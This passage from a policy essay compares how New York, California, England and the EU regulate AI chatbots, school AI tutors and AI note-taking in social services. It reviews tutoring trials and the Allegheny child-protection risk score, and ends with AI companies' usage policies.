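The differences matter most when a child mentions self-harm. New York's new law doesn't require a chatbot to refer her to a crisis service, but the state's earlier law on AI companions does. Privacy Security Academy's *AI Chatbots and the Future of Online Safety* (2025) lists the earlier law's duties as reminding users that they aren't talking to a human and identifying thoughts of suicide or self-harm. But that law covers a narrower range of products. A general assistant could therefore be subject to the ban on flattery yet have no duty under either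 law to refer her to a helpline.

New York's memory rule could also make her less safe. If she comes back the next day and asks how to hide marks on her arm, the earlier conversation shows why the question is dangerous. The new law seems to stop the chatbot from using that conversation, because it concerns her health and comes from an earlier session. The rule is meant to stop companies from building an intimate profile of a child. California does this without the same danger, because its limit on memory doesn't apply to information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general should make the same exception by regulation if the statute allows it.

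A smaller problem is that California's one-hour limit has no stated exception for emergencies, so it could end a session just after a child has said that she hurts herself. An operator could avoid this by keeping the conversation, or at least the link to the helpline, open until she has reached someone.

These results depend heavily on how each law defines its scope. Rules based on function, such as New York's and California's, apply from the homework question onwards, so the company can't escape them by calling its product a study aid. Rules based on product type are easier for a company to apply, but they can miss the danger, as the Online Safety Act does when its coverage depends on whether a chatbot searches the web. They work better for a recognisable object, such as AI chatbot toys for children under 16, on which California has put a four-year moratorium, according to DanvilleSanRamon.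 A test based on likely child users, as in the Children's Code, protects children whose age the company hasn't checked, but it would help this girl only if its rules covered conversation as well as data.

### Objections to the laws

Some terms in New York's law are vague. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, as saying it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law also doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If each flattering reply counts separately, a thousand of them could cost a company $25 million.

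The strongest argument against a precise list is that it is easy to evade. If a law banned only the words "I am your friend", a company could produce the same attachment with different words. The attorney general can also issue regulations to clarify the law's terms, but companies have only two months between the law's signing and the date it takes effect. Pairs of sample replies, one lawful and one not, would help them more than further definitions. The FDA already uses paired examples in its guidance on decision-support software.

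Age checks raise a separate problem because a company has to check adults to find the children. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a New York business group's memo against an earlier version of the bill, argued that mandatory checks contradict the bill's standard of "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. The signed law keeps both the checks and the standard, but they can work together because a company that doesn't know a user's age can give her the restricted version. The drawback is that an adult must prove her age before a chatbot may offer her an opinion.

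New York reduces the privacy risk by requiring an alternative to government ID and by making companies delete the data. California relies mainly on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store sends to the app, so the chatbot company need not see a document. The bracket will be wrong if a child borrows her father's phone. A chatbot company can skip the check and give everyone the protections meant for children, but then adults get the two-hour limit too unless the company knows their age.

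Alerts to parents can expose a child to the people she fears. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the progress statement that preceded its July response, quotes a young person who said social media helps LGBTQ+ children feel safe when they can't come out to anyone in real life. If such a child mentions suicide to a chatbot, an alert could reveal to her parents both that she is suicidal and that she is LGBTQ+. But a parent can remove the means of suicide, stay with the child and take her to hospital, none of which a chatbot can do.

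California reasonably lets a chatbot's operator choose between a parent and a helpline when a threat is imminent. The operator can avoid the parent if an alert could put the child in serious danger, although it will often not know what the child's home is like. The law is weaker once the operator knows from a child's conversations that she has already seriously harmed herself. The operator must then notify a parent if practicable, with no stated exception for a child whom the notice would endanger. Legislators should add that exception and let the operator contact a crisis service or child-protection agency instead.

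Some also worry that restrictions will take away help children already get. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that age verification and bans cut children off from a technology's benefits without addressing its risks. Stanciuc reports a tech industry group's warning that New York's law could take tutoring tools away from teenagers. The department's progress statement gives this worry some support, since young people said that AI tools had helped them through tough times.

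Supporters answer that children could still use chatbots under these laws, which ban only certain features. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from the advocacy group that helped write New York's bill, describes the targets as features that simulate companionship through personification, emotional engagement and user data. A chatbot without them could still explain fractions. California also states that its restrictions don't prevent a chatbot from giving a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

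This is a good answer if companies build a version for children, but companies may find it cheaper to exclude children. Under SB 1119, an operator that bars children mainly has to check ages and publish how it does so. It avoids the risk assessment, the crisis protocol for children and the audit. The 14-year-old would then lose both her homework help and the crisis referral, and might move to an app that doesn't comply with the law. California could find out how often children are excluded by requiring large operators to report how many child accounts they close.

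## Which school tasks may AI do with pupils?

A pupil at school has teachers nearby, unlike a child alone with a chatbot at home. Schools in England also have a designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. A school can therefore choose, for each task, whether an AI system's output goes to staff or straight to pupils. The choice depends largely on who could correct the output.

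| Task | Who receives the output | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | The teacher | The teacher, before the lesson |
| Marking | The teacher, or the pupil and her school record | The teacher, if she checks the marks before they count; otherwise a pupil has to notice and complain |
| Feedback | The pupil, sometimes through the teacher | The teacher, if she reads it first; otherwise the pupil, who may not know enough to |
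| Tutoring | The pupil, within seconds | The pupil, or a teacher who later spots the misunderstanding |
| Noticing distress | The safeguarding lead, and the pupil if the software shows her a helpline | The safeguarding lead can dismiss a false alarm, but nobody can correct an alert that the software never sent |

Lesson planning is the easiest case because the teacher knows the subject and the class, and can fix a bad plan before the lesson. Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards* describes Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson-planning assistant for teachers.

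AI marking is mediated when a teacher checks the marks on a practice test before returning them, but direct when the marks automatically move a pupil into a lower set, even if she never uses the software. The EU's AI Act treats software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk. Feedback needs checking sooner than marks, because a teacher can correct a wrong mark a week later, but by then the pupil may have followed bad advice and rewritten a good paragraph.

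### England's standards for school products

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards for schools and colleges in England. It is guidance, mainly for the companies that supply them, and the current version dates from 19 January 2026. The Department for Education used that update to add standards on pupils' cognitive development. The standards divide as follows:

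- Tools that pupils use should meet standards on filtering, monitoring, cognitive development, emotional and social development, and mental health.
- Tools for pupils and tools for teachers should both meet standards on security, privacy, intellectual property, design and testing, governance, and manipulation.

Most of the rules written with children in mind therefore don't apply to lesson-planning software. The ban on manipulation still matters, because it covers flattery and unjustified confidence, and a tired teacher is more likely to accept a bad plan if the software presents it confidently.

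The department is less clear about whether feedback tools count as products for pupils. It treats marking and feedback as one use and says these tools may give feedback to both pupils and teachers, but it leaves that use out of its examples of products for pupils. The examples aren't exhaustive, so a tool that sends comments straight to pupils should still have to meet the pupil standards, though a supplier could argue otherwise. The department could settle this by adding marking and feedback to the examples.

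Suppose the chatbot had been a school tutor that met these standards when the 14-year-old asked it for homework help, then for friendship, and then mentioned self-harm.

When a pupil asks an AI tutor about her history essay, it shouldn't write the essay for her. By default, it should ask her to attempt a first step or explain what she already understands, then give hints, then more detail. It should show a full solution only after she has made a genuine attempt. It should also detect cognitive offloading, which means getting the software to do her thinking, and tell her teacher how often it happens. Signs include pasting in text instead of writing it and clicking a button that reveals the answer. But a pupil who drafted her essay in another program would also paste it in, so the teacher should treat these reports as a reason to ask her about it, not as proof.

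When a pupil asks an AI tutor to be her friend, the tutor shouldn't try to build a relationship. It should avoid phrases like "I think", except in short role-play for teaching, and shouldn't invite her to talk about her feelings. It should remind her that AI can't replace human relationships, and enforce a time limit that only a teacher or administrator can reset. If she keeps greeting it, seems reluctant to end sessions or often discusses her family, it should notify the safeguarding lead of possible emotional dependence. Routine reports to teachers should show how much personal information she shares without revealing what she wrote.

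When a pupil mentions self-harm, the tutor should direct her to human help and alert the safeguarding lead, whose contact details the school must enter before it can activate the product. This protects her better than the companion-chatbot laws do, because the alert reaches a professional who can find her at break. But the department leaves the supplier and school to agree how fast an urgent alert must arrive. Alerts may be needed at night, when the safeguarding lead is probably asleep, because the department lists heavy night-time use as a warning sign.

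The department also sets no limit on how many cases the software may miss or how many false alarms it may raise. An essay on *Romeo and Juliet* could trigger a false alarm because it mentions suicide, and a safeguarding lead who receives thirty such alerts a week may skim the one that matters. The tutor shouldn't ask pupils about their feelings, so it will detect only distress they reveal unprompted. Schools can reasonably use it as an extra source of warnings, but not as a reason for teachers to watch pupils less closely.

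None of this requires a teacher to approve the tutor's replies beforehand. The department relies on limits built into the product, escalation and later reports, so it accepts pupils using the tutor directly.

### Pupils alone with an AI tutor

Education Week (2026) distinguishes human tutoring with AI support, AI tutoring with human support, and AI-only tutoring. "Human support" can mean that a tutor approves every message before the pupil sees it, or only that a tutor walks round the room while pupils chat with the AI. The second arrangement is still direct use.

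A trial at a Turkish high school gives the clearest evidence on how the design of an AI tutor affects learning when pupils use it directly. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 (aged roughly 14 to 17), to three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help.

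The groups differed only during practice. One used GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT at the time. Another used GPT Tutor. Both tools ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor was instructed to give hints without revealing answers, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes. The comparison group had only textbooks and notes.

In practice, pupils using GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the comparison group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 percent lower than the comparison group, about 27 points out of 100 instead of 32. The GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as the comparison group, so that version's guardrails largely prevented the harm, but the tutor produced no measurable gain.

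*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a preprint of the study, concludes that the harm came mainly from pupils using GPT Base as a crutch and not engaging with the maths, rather than from its mistakes. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it that message themselves, it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. Models now make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but pupils can rely on a more accurate model even more easily, so the result is not as outdated as it may seem.

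### AI behind a human tutor

In 2024, researchers tested software that suggests replies to a human tutor during online maths sessions in a school district in the southern United States (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024). The tutor can edit a suggestion, ask for another or ignore it, so the pupil receives only what the tutor has chosen to send.

J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial in which researchers randomly gave 388 tutors the software and left 395 without it. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6, aged about 8 to 12, over two months. With the software, 66 percent of pupils passed the short test at the end of a session, and 62 percent passed without it. Among pupils of lower-rated tutors, the figures were 65 and 56 percent. The software cost about $20 per tutor per year, so even a small gain is attractive. But the trial wasn't set up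 to measure end-of-year results, and some tutors found the suggestions too advanced for the children.

A British trial in May and June 2025 gave the AI a larger role. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi report on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Whenever a pupil got a unit's first question wrong, the platform either showed a pre-written hint (91 pupils) or opened a chat with a tutor (74 pupils). It randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, which drafted messages for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.

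Pupils corrected their mistake 93.0 percent of the time after a LearnLM session, 91.2 percent after a session with a human tutor alone and 65.4 percent after a hint. They answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2, 60.7 and 56.2 percent of the time, respectively. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on that question is promising but uncertain, since the trial's range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

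Tutors approved 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. That rate would fall far short of Utah's 98 percent test for psychiatric prescriptions, but most of the disagreements weren't about mistakes. About 44 percent of the edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 20 percent changed the tone, for instance to greet a child the tutor had helped before. A low agreement rate can therefore mean that the professional is improving the output rather than protecting the pupil from mistakes.

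The researchers found only five factual errors and no harmful content. But they seem to have searched only the messages that tutors had changed, so they would have missed any error a tutor approved by mistake. The trial also had no group that used LearnLM without a tutor, so it shows that LearnLM and tutors work well together, but not how pupils would have done with unedited drafts.

### AI in the classroom

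Teachers usually can't read every message when a class uses an AI tutor, so pupils use it directly while the teacher runs the lesson. Google DeepMind tested this arrangement in a trial whose results Ghahramani (2026) announced in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. The technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), covers 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly maths lessons, while the rest had ordinary lessons.

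The teacher wrote the opening prompts, introduced the topic and put pupils in pairs to work with Gemini. She then led a discussion of what they had learned. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the ordinary classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true gain could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Pupils who were already stronger in maths gained more, so the lessons probably widened the gap between them and their classmates.

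The gains were much smaller in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). The pupils were in grades 6 to 8, aged about 11 to 14, and were behind in maths. In daily remedial sessions, some year groups practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. The others had their usual remedial teaching, often with other practice software without an AI tutor.

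The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 for pupils who took part for a full year. Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains. Almost all pupils tried the AI tutor, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen pupil could use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

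Teachers in Sierra Leone built whole lessons around the AI, but that may not explain the difference. The countries, pupils and software differed too, and a teacher or specialist also led the Tennessee sessions.

### What does the teacher add?

None of these trials isolates the teacher's role. The Sierra Leone researchers trained both groups' teachers in the same way, so the training can't explain the gain. But the classes that used Gemini also got a new lesson structure and worked in pairs, so the trial can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of those changes. The Tennessee trial has a similar problem because the practice programme changed along with the AI. Tutor CoPilot's researchers measured how much AI helps a tutor, so their results don't show how much a tutor adds when pupils use AI.

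In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned primary school pupils in two American districts to use an AI reading tutor alone or with a helper who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. The 120 pupils with a helper read 71 to 80 percent more stories per week than the 235 without one. But their reading scores didn't improve, because even with a helper they used the software for only a few minutes a week. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and older pupils in the other, so the result shows little about what a trained teacher would add.

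A better test would give every class the same AI tutor and the same amount of time with it, then randomly vary what the teacher does. The teacher could leave pupils to work alone, lead a discussion afterwards, or read their conversations with the tutor and follow up on misunderstandings. That would show schools which of these jobs is worth a teacher's time.

The trials measured test scores, correct answers and use of the software, but not whether pupils became emotionally dependent on an AI tutor or whether it missed signs of abuse or self-harm. The LearnLM researchers checked the AI's drafts for harmful content, but a tutor can give a harmless reply about fractions and still ignore a child who has just written that she is afraid to go home. The trials therefore don't support replacing an adult who might notice such signs.

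### Can pupils and teachers see what goes wrong?

The argument for letting AI tutor pupils directly is that its mistakes are easy to correct. If an AI tutor explains fractions badly, the pupil will probably get a question wrong the next day, and the teacher can explain fractions again. Under Utah's rule of taking more care with harms that are severe or hard to undo, this mistake would call for much less care than a mistaken prescription. Requiring a teacher to approve each message would also eliminate much of the cost savings.

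A pupil may learn less without making any visible mistakes. In the Turkish trial, pupils who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had. A pupil's own opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether the tutor is helping.

Homework can also mislead the teacher. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to give it, using ten years of data from the maths platform ALEKS. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, and didn't detectably change among fifth graders.

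According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, college students in the study answered more word problems correctly when unsupervised. But their success rate on supervised placement tests fell from about 80 to about 60 percent, while their results on graph problems didn't decline. The researchers couldn't see whether students were using AI, but it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only the word problems and disappear under supervision. These students were probably using general chatbots, so the result is weaker evidence about tutors that withhold answers.

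Both sides are right about different harms. A bad explanation tends to get noticed, but pupils' lack of practice stays hidden as long as they have the AI's help. This favours letting pupils use a tutor directly if it withholds answers and their teacher regularly gives them short tests without it. The Department for Education's reports on offloading help, but can't replace these tests because they don't cover what pupils paste into other chatbots. A ten-minute quiz every week or two would take the teacher far less time than reading the conversations, and would also show her which pupils had stopped using the tutor and needed her help instead.

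## Where do social services draw the line between office work and contact with families?

Social services mostly let AI help with the writing and leave visits, support and decisions to people. But those decisions depend on what is in the file, so a mistake made in the office can harm a child who never used the software. A teacher can use a short quiz to find out whether an AI tutor has misled a pupil, but a family under investigation has no such check, because it may not see what staff and their software write about it until much later.

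### What counts as office work

Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, describes the main tools that councils were using or testing in children's social care:

- Transcription software turns a recorded visit or meeting into text, and often into a summary with a list of actions.
- Virtual assistants schedule appointments, manage emails and answer questions.
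- Drafting tools write case notes, referrals, reports and care plans from recordings or existing records.
- Search tools answer questions about a child's file in ordinary language. North Yorkshire's finds a safety plan in about 10 seconds, where a social worker used to need 3 minutes.

The report separates the overheads of social work from its function. AI may handle the overheads, which are communication, procedure and finding information, if a person checks or monitors its output. People keep the function, which is relationships, direct work, support and decisions, although a social worker may use AI to improve her own practice. One reason is that few people trust software to predict what will happen to a family. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025), written for the profession's regulator in England, also concluded that AI was not yet reliable for predicting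 risk or making decisions.

Councils have good reason to want help with administrative work. Research in Practice cites a survey of 350 social workers, who worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 hours on computer work and paperwork and 11 hours face to face with children and families.

The line between office work and contact with families is clear for scheduling a meeting but less clear for case notes, because a social worker who decides what to write down is already deciding what matters. Recording software also has to be in the room. Some children dislike it because it reminds them of police interviews, and some social workers won't use it with adults who have paranoia or schizophrenia. In North Tyneside and Northumberland, social workers wrote records together with children on tablets running AI software that could send the result straight to the family. Recording became part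 of direct work with families there, and probably improved, because the children could see what was in their records.

### How much time do AI notes save?

Kevin Yong of the children's charity Coram called transcription and summarising "relatively low risk" in *The Big Debate* (Hayes, 2024). Councils seem to have agreed, as 85 local authorities were using the same transcription tool by 2025 (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice?*). Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that published a study of these tools in February 2026, for which it held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities.

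Oliver Bruff, who worked on the study, described its results in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents. Others saved two or three minutes here and there, and some saved nothing because they checked every line. Many said they could pay more attention to a family when they weren't taking notes.

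At the same event Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, said staff in his council's pilot had saved up to nine hours a week. The council has since trained 1,100 people to use the tool, and about 300 of them use it regularly. The council hasn't yet measured whether families get more of their social workers' time. Research in Practice doubted that families would, because social workers already work beyond their contracted hours and may use the saved time to go home earlier. That would still help families if fewer social workers left the job and children kept the same social worker for longer.

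Morgan said he had never meant the tool to cut costs, but other councils may see it differently. Worcestershire is cutting 22 social care jobs, and an AI tool could help replace them (Eichler, 2026, *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*). Parker warns that councils must leave social workers enough of the saved time to review what the software writes. This will be hard for a council that has already cut jobs to match the time saved.

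### How a false sentence reaches a court

One social worker in the Ada Lovelace study deleted a reference in her AI-written record to suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Others found wrong names, or a note that covered the weather and the family's pets when it should have focused on how the parents' arguments were distressing the child.

Some social workers read through the AI-generated text for two minutes before pasting it into the council's system, while others spend hours checking it. Nobody in the study thought errors were getting into their own records, but some saw what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Some social workers are therefore probably missing errors in their own records.

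Suppose a social worker misses an invented sentence in an AI-generated note, saying that a mother has talked about killing herself. She saves the note and later changes jobs. Her successor asks the search tool whether there are any worries about the mother's mental health, and it returns the sentence. He copies it into a chronology for the family court, and a psychologist reads the chronology before meeting the mother. The judge deciding whether to remove the child now has several documents that mention suicidal thoughts, all because of the same invented sentence. The mother can deny saying it, but a mother who had said it might also deny it for fear of losing her child. If the council has deleted the recording, nobody can check what she said.

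A professional handled the output at every stage of this example, so the use was mediated, but only the first social worker could have recognised the sentence as false.

A child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to help draft a report that described a doll that had been used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy", according to *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025). The error made the child's home look safer than it was. The state's information commissioner found in a 2024 investigation that the worker had submitted the report to the Children's Court. The commissioner concluded that the error hadn't changed the court's decision, but banned generative AI from the state's child protection work.

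Some British councils have a narrower rule that bans AI transcription only in statutory work, such as formal child protection. This covers the documents most likely to reach a court. But a note of an ordinary visit can become evidence a year later, when the family's situation has changed, and nobody can know at the time which notes will.

### Who answers for the record?

Social workers take full responsibility for what the software writes, according to the Ada Lovelace researchers. The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the researchers' warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for the software's errors. It is unclear how much of the blame a court would put on the council or the software company.

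Health care doesn't offer a ready-made alternative. Bruff said in the webinar that the medicines regulator treats transcription tools in health care as medical devices. But six months later, none of the 27 AI scribes in use in the National Health Service was regulated as one, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Department for Education published England's first national guidance on AI in children's and adults' social care, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, on 20 November 2026. It is non-statutory, so councils have no new legal duty to follow it. Its principles include accountability and professional oversight. When it came out, the chief social worker for children and families said that organisations must take responsibility for how their staff use AI. This divides blame better than the present arrangement,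 because a social worker can't test the software or decide how many cases she has.

The public also cares about checking. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) gave each of 1,127 carers one of three descriptions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, AI took the notes and the social worker checked the summary. In the third, AI took the notes and no check was mentioned. Ratings of the process fell sharply in the third group. With a check, AI notes scored higher than handwritten ones on transparency, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. However, the carers were told only that the social worker checked the summary, which would be true of a two-minute skim as well as a careful reading.

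### Assessing adults who need care

Under England's Care Act, a council assesses what help an adult needs with daily life. In a Swindon pilot, an AI tool cut the average time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). It also cut the assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes.

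The department presents both as savings, but the conversation is the part of the job that the tool was supposed to protect. Some of the lost hour was probably note-taking. Morgan's staff estimated that they used to spend 30 to 40 percent of the time in some complex meetings writing things down. But even if note-taking took up 40 percent of a 90-minute conversation, that would leave 54 minutes of talk, much longer than the new average. A woman with dementia might say at the start that she cooks for herself, and only later mention that she hasn't used the stove since spring. Swindon should find out whether staff identify as many needs in the shorter assessments as they did in the longer ones.

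A summary can also be unfair even if everything in it is true. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the case notes of 617 adults receiving care in London, made male and female versions of each, and had language models summarise both. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for the men. A manager using these summaries to decide who gets more help could give a woman less than a man whose notes are otherwise identical.

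A social worker couldn't catch this by checking, because she sees only the summary of the real person. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so a council could avoid the problem by choosing a different model. Both models are old, so a council would need to repeat the test on whatever model its supplier uses today, and again whenever the supplier changes it.

### A risk score for every family

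The best-known attempt to give AI a larger role in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016. When someone phones the county with a concern about a child, usually neglect, a call screener must decide whether to send someone to investigate. (The law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, whatever the score.)

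The tool searches the county's records on the child and the adults involved. Versions of it have used past contact with child welfare services, time in jail, juvenile probation, mental health treatment and public benefits, but not race. The tool then gives the screener a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the county is to place the child in foster care within two years.

That predicts what the county will do, not what will happen to the child at home. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the records come mostly from public services, which poorer families use more. Therapy that a parent pays for privately does not appear in them.

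The screener can disregard most scores, but the highest ones lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrules it. A person can therefore still review the decision before it takes effect, though a busy supervisor who does nothing has in effect agreed with the software. The county doesn't show the score to the caseworker who investigates, so it can't influence what she sees when she visits the family.

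Three studies examined how the staff used this power:

- De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, took advantage of a technical fault that had caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.
- Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20 percent with the tool alone, and was 9 percent with the screeners.
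- Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found from interviews and observation that screeners knew little about how the tool worked out its scores, and felt pressure from managers not to disagree with it too often.

The first two results are good evidence that the screeners' power to override the tool mattered here. They could override it because they had just spoken to the caller and had information that the tool lacked. A judge reading an invented sentence in a chronology has no such information. The studies also don't show that every override was right, since a smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the screeners found the children in most danger.

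Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022. The Associated Press reported in early 2023 that the US Justice Department was looking into complaints that Allegheny's tool might discriminate against parents with disabilities. The county defended the tool and kept using it.

### Europe's test for office tasks

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal test for which office tasks are harmless. It doesn't bind English councils, but it is a useful way to compare their tools. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including software that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Under Article 6(3), a system on that list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The Act applies this exemption to systems intended for any of four purposes:

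- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a report;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by searching files, translating documents or processing speech.

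A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them, for example by predicting their health, reliability or behaviour. The table applies the test to tools that a social services department might use when deciding who gets help.

| Tool | Closest condition | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a visit | Preparatory task | Exempt |
| Correcting the grammar of a social worker's own note | Improving finished human work | Exempt |
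| Flagging assessments that differ from a team's usual decisions | Detecting deviations | Exempt if a person reviews what it flags |
| Summarising a file before an assessment | Preparatory task | Exempt if it only restates the file; high-risk if it evaluates the person |
| Scoring a named person's risk | None, because it is profiling | High-risk |

Summaries are the hardest task to classify. "The mother said she sleeps four hours a night" restates the file, but "The mother appears to be struggling with her mental health" evaluates her, and software that regularly wrote such evaluations would arguably be profiling. The same product could write both kinds of sentence on the same page, depending on what a social worker asked for.

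The test also depends on a system's intended purpose, not on how much harm an error would cause. A tool intended for transcription is still classed as one even if its transcripts include suicidal thoughts that nobody expressed. Its maker must document why it considers the tool exempt, but avoids most of the duties that would require it to look for such errors.

Agencies use scores like Allegheny's to decide whom to investigate, not who is eligible for a service, and Annex III doesn't mention child protection investigations. If such a score falls outside the list, the profiling rule doesn't apply to it either. A European agency might therefore face stricter rules for using a score to offer families a parenting class than for using it to send an investigator. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the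 Commission missed that date. The guidelines should make clear how to classify child protection scores and case summaries.

Two other provisions mention vulnerable people. Article 9(9) requires makers of high-risk systems to consider whether their systems are likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups. It doesn't apply to exempt tools, so a company could sell note-taking software for child protection without having to consider this risk. Article 5(1)(b) applies to all AI systems and has been in force since February 2025. It prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation if this is meant to distort their behaviour or has that effect, and if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A voice agent that makes daily care calls to a lonely older man and talks him into handing over his savings would break this rule. The rule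 wouldn't cover a false sentence in his file, because that doesn't change how he behaves.

An amendment postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Councils can act before the EU or their own governments do. When they buy software that writes case notes, they could require it to link every statement to the moment in the recording that supports it, and keep the recording for as long as the family might need to challenge the note. The social worker could then check the most important sentences in a couple of minutes, and a judge could still check them a year later.

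## How do AI companies draw the line in their own rules?

A council that buys note-taking software can put conditions in the contract, and the company whose AI model runs inside the software also sets conditions for its customers in different fields and countries. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced new versions of these conditions in November 2026. Both companies require some human involvement when a customer's product gives people medical advice, but Anthropic is much more specific about who must be involved and when.

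### Anthropic wants the review first

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It has extra requirements for eleven "high-risk" areas. Four of them cover most of the tasks that matter to patients, pupils and families:

- Medical: diagnosing a condition, interpreting someone's symptoms or test results to diagnose or triage them, or recommending or changing a treatment. Mental health conditions count.
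- Healthcare access: setting someone's place on a waiting list, or deciding who is eligible for care.
- Education: ranking applicants, grading exams that decide admission or graduation, or suspending a pupil.
- Public services: deciding who gets benefits or essential services, and how much.

The other seven are law, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, and legal status and disputes.

In all eleven, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the AI's recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, or before anyone acts on it. A doctor who reads a sample of prescriptions the next morning wouldn't meet this requirement. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, the authority to change the output, and a licence if the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

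The rule seems to prevent a company from using Claude to run a live therapy chatbot like Therabot, because nobody can review each reply before the patient reads it. The policy has no exception for FDA-authorised products, or for conversations that a therapist follows as they happen, which Colorado allows. Education about stress or sleep is exempt as wellness content, so Anthropic's customers face much the same unclear boundary between wellness and treatment as companies do under the FDA's policy.

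Internal drafting and summarising are exempt too, as long as the draft isn't the final recommendation. A social worker's AI-written case note would usually be exempt, even if the AI had invented a sentence about suicidal thoughts.

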